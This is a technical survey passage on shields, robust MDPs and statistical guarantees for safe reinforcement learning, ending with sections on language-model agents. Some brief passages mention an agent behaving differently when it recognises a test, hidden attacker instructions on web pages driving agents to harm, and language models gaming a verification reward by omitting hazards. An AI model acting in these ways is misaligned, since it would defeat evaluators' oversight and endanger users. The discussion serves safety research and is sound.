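*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents the most accessible tool, a Python library called TempestPy. It is built on the shield generator Tempest, which uses Storm. The user supplies a PRISM model, a safety property and a threshold. TempestPy then computes the risk of every action in every state and connects the shield to Gymnasium, a standard interface for reinforcement learning environments.

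The library offers two ways to apply a shield. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses, which requires a training algorithm that can handle such lists. A post-shield replaces an action after the agent has chosen it. A post-shield works with any algorithm but may distort learning, because the agent observes the results of actions it did not choose.

Writing the model is usually the hardest part. For grid worlds, the companion library MiniGridSafe generates it automatically. The model can also include other agents, which the shield treats as adversaries that always make the worst possible move. In one test, with the threshold set to zero, the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent. The shielded agent soon learned to reach its goal and kept away from the opponent, while an agent without a shield never learned to do this.

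For thresholds above zero, the user should not read the threshold as a limit on the failure probability of a run. Like the δ-shield, TempestPy's shield judges each action separately. It allows an action if its risk is at most the threshold, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. Suppose an action fails with probability 0.05 and otherwise returns the agent to a state from which it could avoid failure completely. With a threshold of 0.05, the shield allows this action every time. An agent that takes it 100 times fails with probability

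$$1 - 0.95^{100} = 0.994.$$

Pranger and Könighofer write that the shield provably enforces the threshold, which is true of each action's risk but not of the risk over the whole run. They acknowledge that the tool only works for small state spaces, because it lists every state of the model. Heck and colleagues have published a prototype of their safe shields, also based on Storm.

A shield can be as hard to understand as the network, because it is usually a large table of states and allowed actions. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) explains such tables with a hierarchy of small decision trees. In the paper's example, the top tree classifies a state as critical because an obstacle is between 3 and 10 m away. A tree for critical states then shows that only braking is safe because the distance is less than 5 m. These trees are several orders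 of magnitude smaller than the shield.

### What a shield assumes

The guarantee requires a correct model. If each shortcut in the robot example actually fails with probability 0.15, a safe shield computed with 0.1 still allows one of them, and the failure probability is $0.15 + 0.85 \times 0.1 = 0.235$ instead of 0.19. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues concede that the assumption is strong, but reply that most shielding methods share it and that the model needs to cover only what matters for safety, as in *Pac-Man*. Engineers who don't know the probabilities have to estimate them, and the guarantee then depends on the estimation error.

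The shield also needs accurate information about the present state. If the car's sensor reports a wall at 43 m when it is at 41 m, the shield allows cruising at 20 m/s and the car can no longer stop in time. In TempestPy, the user writes a function that translates observations into states of the model, and an error in that function has the same effect. An engineer can allow for a known sensor error by shielding against the worst state consistent with the reading, but the shield then blocks more actions. Researchers have also developed shields for environments that the agent can only partly observe.

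The guarantee holds only if every action passes through the shield and every replacement takes effect in time. Removing the shield after training is risky even if the agent has performed well, because an agent trained with a pre-shield has never tried the blocked actions and may not have learned to avoid them.

Finally, a sufficiently safe action has to be available. Rieder and colleagues call a state dangerous if every action in it exceeds the threshold. Their shield then allows only the safest action, as TempestPy's pre-shield does, but its risk is still above the threshold. The safe shields of Heck and colleagues avoid this problem as long as the lowest achievable failure probability from the initial state is within the limit. If it is not, no policy meets the limit, so no shield can help. Some engineers use a simple fixed fallback such as braking or landing, but braking is not always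 the safest action, for example when another car is close behind.

### Shielding compared with verification

Verification after training and shielding answer different questions, as the table shows.

| | Verifying the network | Shielding the network |
|---|---|---|
| What the proof covers | One fixed policy | Every policy behind the shield |
| Result | The policy's failure probability, or a bound on it | A limit that the engineer chose in advance |
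| When the guarantee applies | After training | During and after training |
| States to analyse | Those the policy can reach | Those any policy could reach |
| Effect on reward | None, but the policy may fail the check | Blocked actions may lower it |

Shielding often requires more computation than verifying a single policy when the state space is large. Gross needed to build only a small fraction of the model's states to verify the platelet ordering policy. A shield has to work for any policy, so the engineer would need the lowest achievable failure probability for every state. A simplified model can reduce the number of states if some variables don't affect safety.

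A shield's effect on reward depends on whether the engineer adds it before or after training. If she adds it afterwards, it may block actions that the network relies on. If she trains the network with the shield in place, the network can adapt. With a risk allowance, the best achievable reward is then the same as for any other method that meets the limit. A shield can also speed up learning when failures end runs early. On one of Pranger and Könighofer's tasks, an icy path beside lava, shielded agents earned high rewards early in training. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava.

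An engineer can also combine verification with shielding. Pranger and Könighofer cite a 2024 method that verifies the network first and activates the shield only in regions where the network might be unsafe. An engineer can also verify the shielded policy, as Heck and colleagues did to obtain the failure probabilities for their log-based shields. For the random agent in the power management task with a limit of 0.05, the actual failure probability behind the shield was 0.006. From the shield alone, the engineer would have known only that it was at most 0.05.

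## Guarantees when the dynamics are learned or unknown

Model checking, interval abstraction, certificates and shields all assume that the model is correct. In the cliff example, a small change in one probability made the true risk almost eight times the certified risk. For most real systems, engineers must estimate the transition probabilities from data. They therefore need to know how much an error in the model can change the failure probability, and how to compute a bound that allows for that error.

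### How model error accumulates

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes. Suppose that, for every state and action, the model's distribution over next states is within a distance $\eta$ of the real one. We can then draw the random outcomes of the model and the real system so that they agree with probability at least $1-\eta$ at each step. The argument that compared a network with its extracted tree now gives

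$$\big|P_k^{\text{real}} - P_k^{\text{model}}\big| \leq k\eta.$$

An error of 0.001 per step can therefore shift a 100-step failure probability by up to 0.1. The shift is nearly that large if the model leaves out a failure that has probability 0.001 at every step.

When a policy rarely fails, the error from an inaccurate model can be far larger than the computed failure probability. Gross computed a stockout probability of 0.029 over 200 steps for his platelet policy. If his model were wrong by 0.001 at each step, the true probability could be as high as 0.229. Most errors have a smaller effect, because they affect states that have little to do with failure or partly cancel out, but the engineer cannot assume this.

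The bound $k\eta$ is useless over unlimited time. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces $k$ with the longest expected time until a run either fails or reaches a part of the model from which it cannot fail. If that time is 50 steps, an error of 0.001 per step shifts the probability of failure by at most 0.05. But the paper's general formula for this time is $N/p^N$, where $N$ is the number of states and $p$ is the smallest transition probability. With ten states and $p = 0.1$, the formula gives $10^{11}$ steps.

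Making the error negligible takes a very large sample. By Okamoto's inequality, estimating one probability to within 0.001 at 95% confidence takes 1.8 million samples, and each action in each state requires that many. It is usually better to accept some uncertainty about the model and include it in the calculation.

### Robust MDPs

A robust MDP gives each state $s$ and action $a$ a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of possible distributions over next states, instead of a single distribution. We can think of it as a game. The agent chooses the actions, and an adversary then chooses a distribution from the set. A policy meets a limit on the failure probability only if it does so against every adversary. The lowest failure probability that the agent can ensure from a state that has not failed satisfies

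$$V(s) = \min_a \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\,V(s').$$

If the real distributions all lie within their sets, the real environment is one of those the robust MDP covers, so any worst-case bound for the robust MDP also holds for the real environment.

Interval MDPs are robust MDPs whose uncertainty sets are defined by intervals on the transition probabilities. When the dynamics are learned, these intervals are wide because the engineer has seen too few transitions, and only more data or more knowledge of the system can narrow them. In Bacci and Parker's abstraction, more computation can narrow the intervals, since their width comes from grouping many states into each box.

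The adversary may choose a different distribution for each state and action, which can make the result too pessimistic. Suppose a robot slips with the same unknown probability in each of 100 cells, and the engineer has 100 trials per cell. Treating the cells separately gives her 100 wide intervals, but if she knows the probability is the same in every cell, she can pool all 10,000 trials to get one narrow interval.

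### Learning the intervals from data

Suppose that the engineer samples an action $N$ times in a state and counts how often it leads to each next state. For each count, she computes an interval that contains the true probability with confidence $1-\tau$. Hoeffding's inequality gives the observed frequency plus or minus

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\tau)}{2N}}.$$

With the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval, the upper limit for a transition that never occurred in the sample is $1-(\tau/2)^{1/N}$.

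All the intervals have to be correct at the same time. By the union bound, the probability that at least one interval misses its true value is at most $m\tau$, where $m$ is the number of possible transitions in the model. This gives a PAC guarantee for the whole model: with probability at least $1-m\tau$ over the data, the robust MDP contains the real one.

The correction for many transitions is manageable because the interval widths depend on $\tau$ only through its logarithm. With 4,624 states and five actions, there are up to 107 million transitions, so 95% confidence in the whole model requires a $\tau$ of about $5 \times 10^{-10}$. After 1,000 samples, the exact upper limit for a transition that never occurred is then 0.022. For a single interval at 95% confidence, the limit would be 0.0037, about a sixth as large.

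### A hazard that never occurred in 1,000 trials

Suppose an action has caused no failures in 1,000 trials. A model that used the observed failure frequency of 0 as the true probability would treat the action as perfectly safe. The table shows what an engineer can conclude at 99% confidence. The second row assumes the agent takes the action 100 times in succession.

| | Hoeffding's inequality | Exact binomial interval |
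|---|---|---|
| Highest failure probability per use | 0.051 | 0.0053 |
| Highest failure probability over 100 uses | 0.995 | 0.41 |
| Clean trials needed for a limit of 0.0001 per use | 265 million | 53,000 |

If she needs only an upper limit, the figures in the first row fall to 0.048 and 0.0046. The Hoeffding interval has the same width whether the observed frequency is 0 or 0.5, although the frequency of a rare event varies much less from sample to sample. When a hazard never occurs in n trials, the Hoeffding upper limit shrinks as 1/√n, while the exact limit shrinks roughly as 1/n.

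Both intervals always include a nonzero probability of the hazard, so if the agent keeps taking the action, the upper bound on its probability of eventually failing is 1.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues consider two extra assumptions that avoid this. One is that the engineer knows which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are. The other is that she knows a lower bound $p_{\min}$ on the probability of every possible transition. Suppose 1,000 trials all led to the same next state, so the other states have a combined probability of at most 0.0053. If $p_{\min} = 0.01$, she can conclude that no other next state is possible. But by using this value, she assumes that there are no one-in-a-million hazards. To detect them, she would have to set $p_{\min}$ to one in a million and run more than five million trials of each action in each state.

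### A shield for a learned model

The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extends the risk allowance from the previous section to robust MDPs. The agent still divides its remaining allowance $q$ among the possible next states, but the shield now accepts an action only if the allowances $q(s')$ are sufficient against the worst distribution in the set:

$$\max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\,q(s') \leq q \qquad\text{and}\qquad q(s') \geq V(s').$$

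The robot in the earlier example has to cross three sections of ground with at most a 0.2 probability of failure. It fails with probability 0.1 on each shortcut and on the last section, which has no detour. Suppose the engineer knows only that these probabilities lie between 0.08 and 0.12. In the worst case, a run with one shortcut fails with probability $1 - 0.88^2 = 0.226$, so the shield no longer lets the robot take one every time. The robot can take the first shortcut with probability up to 0.76 if it then takes the detour. Once the upper limit of the interval falls below 0.1056, the shield always allows one shortcut, as it would with exact knowledge. Getting a single interval that narrow at 95% confidence takes roughly 11,000 samples.

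A shield that treated the observed frequencies as exact would be less conservative. If the observed frequency were 0.08 and the true probability 0.12, the shield would always allow at least one shortcut, and the robot would exceed its limit.

The shield is provably sound, meaning that every policy it allows meets the limit against every adversary. There is also a proof that an agent using the shield never reaches a point where no action is acceptable. Both results hold for the real MDP if it lies within the learned one.

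The shield is also optimal for the robust MDP. If the engineer knows $V$ exactly, the best policy behind the shield earns as much reward as the best policy that meets the limit against every adversary. If she has only an upper bound $\beta$ on $V$, the loss of reward is at most $2B\epsilon$, where $B$ is the largest possible total reward and

$$\epsilon = \frac{e}{e + \nu - \beta(s_0)}.$$

Here $e$ is the largest amount by which $\beta$ exceeds $V$, $\nu$ is the limit, and $s_0$ is the initial state. With $e = 0.001$, $\nu = 0.05$, $\beta(s_0) = 0.03$ and $B = 1$, the loss is at most 0.095. "Optimal" means optimal in the learned model, so the shield can block a policy that is actually safe if its safety cannot yet be proved from the data. A further theorem shows that this loss shrinks as the data improve.

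The experiments covered two versions each of a media streaming task, a grid world with bombs, and *Pac-Man*, with 10 to 20,000 samples per state-action pair and an overall confidence level of 95%. The robust shields stayed within the limit in all of them. With few samples, they greatly reduced the agent's reward, and on a slippery version of *Pac-Man* the intervals were at first too wide to construct a shield. With many samples, the reward came close to that of a shield with exact probabilities. The shield that used observed frequencies often earned more reward with little data but frequently exceeded the limit.

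These measurements are weaker evidence than the theorem. The researchers estimated the failure rate from 15 runs at a time, with three random seeds. Even 45 runs without a failure would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below 0.064, which isn't enough to confirm that ordinary *Pac-Man* met its limit of 0.05. Four of the six tasks had a very lenient limit of 0.5.

The guarantee holds during and after learning, but only once a simulator has sampled every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. As in the earlier shield for *Pac-Man*, the model leaves out the coins, which would multiply the number of states by up to 268 million. The model still has 4,624 states, so taking 20,000 samples for each of four actions in every state would require 370 million samples. A real robot could not collect this data without causing the failures that the shield should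 prevent. A bound based on simulator samples applies to the simulator's dynamics, so the engineer needs separate evidence that the robot behaves the same way.

### Shielding from old data

When an engineer has only a record of how an earlier policy behaved, offline reinforcement learning can train a new policy from it without further interaction. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) use such a record to build a shield. They compute an interval MDP from the recorded transitions, assuming that they know the unsafe states and which transitions are possible. The shield allows an action if, when the safest actions follow it, the worst-case probability of failing to reach the target safely is below a threshold.

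They combine the shield with safe policy improvement, a family of methods that change an existing policy only where the data support the change. "Safe" means that the new policy is unlikely to earn much less reward than the old one. One of these methods keeps the old policy's choice for actions that occur rarely in the data, which is dangerous if the old policy was unsafe. They therefore remove the blocked actions from the old policy first.

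Each experiment was repeated 1,000 times. The largest task was a version of *Pac-Man* with two ghosts and 118,000 states. For every dataset size, the worst ten runs with the shield did better on average than all the runs without it. On all four tasks, the shield helped most when data were scarce. However, these results measure reward. Unsafe states carried a negative reward, so a negative average proves that a policy sometimes fails, but a policy with a positive average may still fail sometimes.

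In these experiments, the theorem gives at least 90% confidence that every allowed action meets the threshold, except where no action does. In that case, Galesloot and colleagues allow the least dangerous actions. The theorem does not bound the failure probability of a whole run, because they deliberately ignore the risk an agent has already taken, as TempestPy does.

The stated confidence level also does not strictly follow. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin around the observed frequency, but the researchers put the margin around an estimate that a prior distribution pulls towards equal probabilities. With the prior they use for *Pac-Man*, a hazard that occurs in 900 of 1,000 trials of an action with two outcomes gets an estimate of 0.893 instead of 0.9. The shift is usually small compared with the margin, and the engineer could correct the problem by centring the margin on the observed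 frequency. The researchers chose Hoeffding's inequality for simplicity, and the exact interval would allow a less restrictive shield from the same data.

No agent acts during offline learning, so the guarantee matters only once the new policy starts acting. An earlier policy collected the data without a shield, and any failures in that data have already happened.

### Relying on a learned estimate of cost

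Sampling every state is impractical when the state space is large or continuous. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses no model and trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate the lowest expected future cost after each action. The agent has a cost budget and proposes a probability for each action, together with the budget it would need afterwards. If the total exceeds the current budget, the shield mixes in a backup action, which is the one with the lowest cost estimated by the critic.

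For example, suppose the budget is 10, the proposed actions use 12 on average and the backup action uses 4. Ignoring discounting, the shield replaces the proposal with the backup action a quarter of the time, because $0.75 \times 12 + 0.25 \times 4 = 10$. A shield that checked actions one at a time might have to block the over-budget actions every time, which could reduce reward more than necessary.

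Let $\Delta$ be the critic's largest error over all states and actions, and $\gamma$ the discount factor for costs. The researchers prove that a shielded policy exceeds its budget by at most about

$$\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\Delta = 0.01$, the excess is at most 2. This may be acceptable for a budget of 10, but not when a run costs 1 if it fails and 0 otherwise. Limiting the excess to 0.01 would then require a critic with an error of at most 0.00005 everywhere, and the expected cost would still understate the failure probability because of the discounting.

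The bound holds throughout training, but $\Delta$ is likely to be large at the start, and the engineer cannot measure it without knowing the true lowest costs. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues cite conditions under which the error shrinks to zero in the long run, but this convergence does not bound the error of her current critic.

In tests on six simulated robot tasks, ProSh stayed under the cost limit from the start on two running tasks and after a short period on two circling tasks. On the two tasks of driving to a goal, it was much safer than most of the alternatives but not always under the limit, and it earned less reward than some unsafe methods. The cost limits were 10 and 5, so these results don't show whether ProSh can keep the probability of failure small. The proof that shielded policies can earn the best possible reward covers only deterministic environments.

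### One shield with three levels of knowledge

*RECREG* shows how the guarantee weakens as the engineer knows less. Its method trains one policy to do the task and another to be as safe as possible. At each step, a shield allows the task policy's action if the risk of taking it and then following the safe policy is within that step's budget. Otherwise the safe policy acts. The method's three modes differ in how the shield finds this risk.

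- With known transition probabilities, the shield computes the risk exactly, and the guarantee holds from the beginning of training.
- With a learned model, the shield estimates the probabilities from the agent's experience and looks a limited number of steps ahead. The guarantee is then statistical.
- Without a model, a critic estimates the risk directly. The theory shows that learning converges, so it does not protect the agent while the critic is still wrong.

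A limited look-ahead can miss a failure that is already unavoidable but still some distance away. The car from the earlier examples needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s. If it is travelling at that speed 30 m from the wall and the shield checks one second ahead, the shield finds no crash and lets the car cruise. The look-ahead must cover at least the car's stopping time.

Small risk limits also require precise estimates. If a limit of 0.05 is spread evenly over 100 steps, each action may have a risk of at most 0.0005. To confirm this with 99% confidence for one action in one state, the agent would need about 9,200 trials without a failure.

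### Shielding whole manoeuvres

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) have the agent choose between options instead of single steps. An option is a policy for a short manoeuvre, such as driving to the next intersection, that runs until a stopping condition is met. Their method builds on an earlier one in which hand-written logical rules give the probability that the next action is safe. Under such rules, accelerating towards a green light may count as safe even though the car will be unable to stop if the light changes.

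A critic learns the probability that a whole option is safe. Along any one path, this is the product of the step probabilities, so an option with five steps, each safe with probability 0.98, has a value of 0.904. These values are provably well defined if every option ends within a fixed number of steps. The shield then multiplies the probability of choosing each option by its safety value and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the agent would choose equally between options with values of 0.9 and 0.3, the shield changes the choice probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25, which raises the probability of completing the chosen option safely from 0.6 to 0.75.

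The shield reduces the risk but sets no upper bound on it. If both options had a safety value of 0.3, the shield would change nothing, and the remaining risk accumulates over several options. The theorem concerns the safety values and does not bound the probability of failure during or after learning.

The method nevertheless worked well in two simulated towns. In the larger one, an agent whose critic was trained beforehand had almost no violations. When the critic learned alongside the agent, the agent had 87% fewer violations than one with unshielded options and 83% fewer than one with a cost constraint. Ascari and colleagues assume that the safety rules are correct and the sensors are noise-free.

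The table compares the methods.

| Method | What the engineer needs | What the theory bounds | Protection during learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust shield | Samples of every action in every state, and the possible transitions or $p_{\min}$ | Failure probability of a run, at a stated confidence | Yes, after the sampling |
| Offline shield | A dataset, the unsafe states and the possible transitions | Risk of each action if the safest actions follow | Not applicable, because no agent acts |
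| ProSh | An accurate critic | Expected discounted cost, plus the critic's error | Yes, but weak while the critic is poor |
| *RECREG*, exact model | The transition probabilities | Failure probability of a run | Yes, from the start |
| *RECREG*, learned model | Enough experience to estimate the model | Failure probability, statistically | As far as the data support the model |
| *RECREG*, no model | A critic that converges | Results of learning in the long run | No |
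| Option shield | Correct rules for single steps | Nothing about the failure probability | No, though violations fell |

### Agents built on language models

An agent built on a large language model repeatedly uses the model to choose an action, such as running a command or sending an email, and adds the result to the text that the model reads. This text could in principle serve as the state, but if it can be 100,000 words long, with 100,000 possibilities for each word, there are $10^{500{,}000}$ possible states. The agent will almost never reach the same state twice, so engineers cannot estimate transition probabilities by counting. The next state also depends on files, websites and people, and there is no agreed way to model these.

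Some methods do not need a model of the dynamics. Statistical testing requires only a way to run the agent and a rule for recognising a failure, and the number of failure-free runs needed for a given bound is the same for any policy. The test tasks have to come from the same distribution as those in operation, which is difficult to arrange when users keep inventing new ones. The bound also fails if the agent recognises a test and behaves differently in it.

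A shield with a limit of zero can also work, because it needs no probabilities. If an agent can make payments only through a program that rejects every payment above 100 euros, the agent cannot make a larger one. The proof concerns the program and the routes around it, so it holds however complicated the language model is. This approach suits failures that an engineer can define by a single forbidden action, but not failures such as giving harmful advice, which depend on the meaning of the text.

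If the language model writes a small policy for a known finite model, as in Gross's experiments, model checking is still possible, and its guarantee covers that policy.

### Fitting a Markov chain to an agent's logs

An engineer could make the state space manageable by sorting the steps of logged runs into a few phases, such as reading, editing and testing. She would count how often each phase follows another, build a Markov chain from the frequencies, and use a model checker to compute the probability of reaching a phase labelled "harm".

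If every logged run is complete and the engineer uses the observed frequencies without adjustment, the chain's overall failure probability is exactly the fraction of logged runs that reached harm, so the chain does not improve on a simple count. The two are equal because the expected number of visits to each phase in the chain matches the average number in the logs, since both satisfy the same equations for the flow into and out of each phase. If no logged run reached harm, the chain gives 0, and the engineer still needs the binomial bound to know how high the true failure probability could plausibly be.

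The chain could be more useful during operation, when a monitor can look up the present phase and report the probability of harm from there. But this relies on the Markov assumption that, given the present phase, earlier events don't affect the probability of harm. Suppose 1,000 logged runs all read a web page and then edit a file. In 100 of them, the page contained hidden instructions from an attacker, and 50 of those runs ended in harm. None of the other 900 did. The chain assigns a 5% probability of harm to every run in the editing phase, although the probability is really 50% after a malicious page and about zero otherwise.

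Intervals do not solve this problem, because the data would give a narrow interval around 0.05 that contains neither true value. The PAC guarantee for learned models therefore does not apply. She could divide editing into two phases, but she would first have to know that the source of the page matters. More phases also require more data. With 50 phases, she would need 688 clean runs through each to show, with 95% confidence overall, that the probability of later harm is at most 0.01 in every phase.

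### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and other researchers proposed a general approach they called "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. Most of the guarantees described so far are small examples of this approach. For the platelet policy, the world model is the MDP of the blood bank, the specification is a PCTL formula about stockouts, and the verifier is Storm.

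These guarantees are hard to extend to an AI system that acts in the wider world, because model error accumulates with each action. If an agent takes 10,000 actions and the engineer wants model error to add at most 0.01 to the failure probability, the bound $k\eta$ requires an error of at most one in a million per action. No model of how people respond to an email is close to that accurate.

A defender of the proposal can reply that the world model does not have to be accurate as long as the true dynamics are among the possibilities it includes, as in a robust MDP. For example, the model could include every possible response a person could give to an email. A proof that covers all these responses would be valid, but it may be impossible to construct, since the worst response to almost any email could be harmful. This argument is most convincing for systems with a narrow task and well-understood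 physics, such as a power grid controller, because engineers already know which disturbances to expect.

Specifying safety is a separate problem. Unlike "the stock is empty", the requirement "nobody comes to harm" does not define a set of states. If an engineer replaces it with a list of measurable conditions, the guarantee covers only those conditions, though she can publish the list so that others can check it for omissions. Finding a proof may also be very hard, but checking one is usually easier. A powerful but untrusted AI system could therefore search for the proof and a small, trusted program could check it, much as a learner proposes a certificate and a verifier checks it.

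### World models written by language models

Someone still has to write the world model, and Delgrange (2026) suggests in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that a language model could do it. The paper outlines a research programme and reports no experiments. Delgrange considers the usual practice of verifying after training too brittle for changing environments, and wants agents to keep updating a model that a verifier can analyse.

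When such an agent meets something new, the language model proposes a formal specification and writes a PRISM program describing the new situation. A model checker such as Storm checks the program against the specification and returns any counterexamples. The language model revises the program, the agent tries a policy based on it, and the process repeats with the new observations. For example, if a delivery robot finds a corridor blocked, the language model rewrites the program and the robot looks for a route that still meets the specification.

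The model checker can prove that a program meets its specification, but not that the program describes the real warehouse. If the language model leaves the forklifts out of the program, the checker will correctly report that the probability of hitting one is zero. Delgrange also suggests using successful verification as a reward for training the language model. This could encourage programs that omit hazards, because those are easier to verify, unless the reward depends equally on how well the program predicts new observations.

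A learned world model can differ from reality, so the agent should estimate the model's error separately for each region. For example, a robot trained mostly in the main corridor might discover a shortcut that the model predicts to be safe, even though the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it. The verifier should mark the shortcut as uncertified until there are enough data, just as a rarely sampled action has a wide interval.

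The available error estimates are not yet good enough for this. Delgrange acknowledges that they are conservative and often assume a fixed data distribution, whereas an agent that keeps learning keeps changing which states it visits. In his earlier work with Nowé and Pérez, the bounds on the difference between the learned and the real failure probability ranged from 13 to 64, and any bound above 1 is uninformative. A verifier that applied such bounds strictly would have to mark the main corridor as uncertified too.
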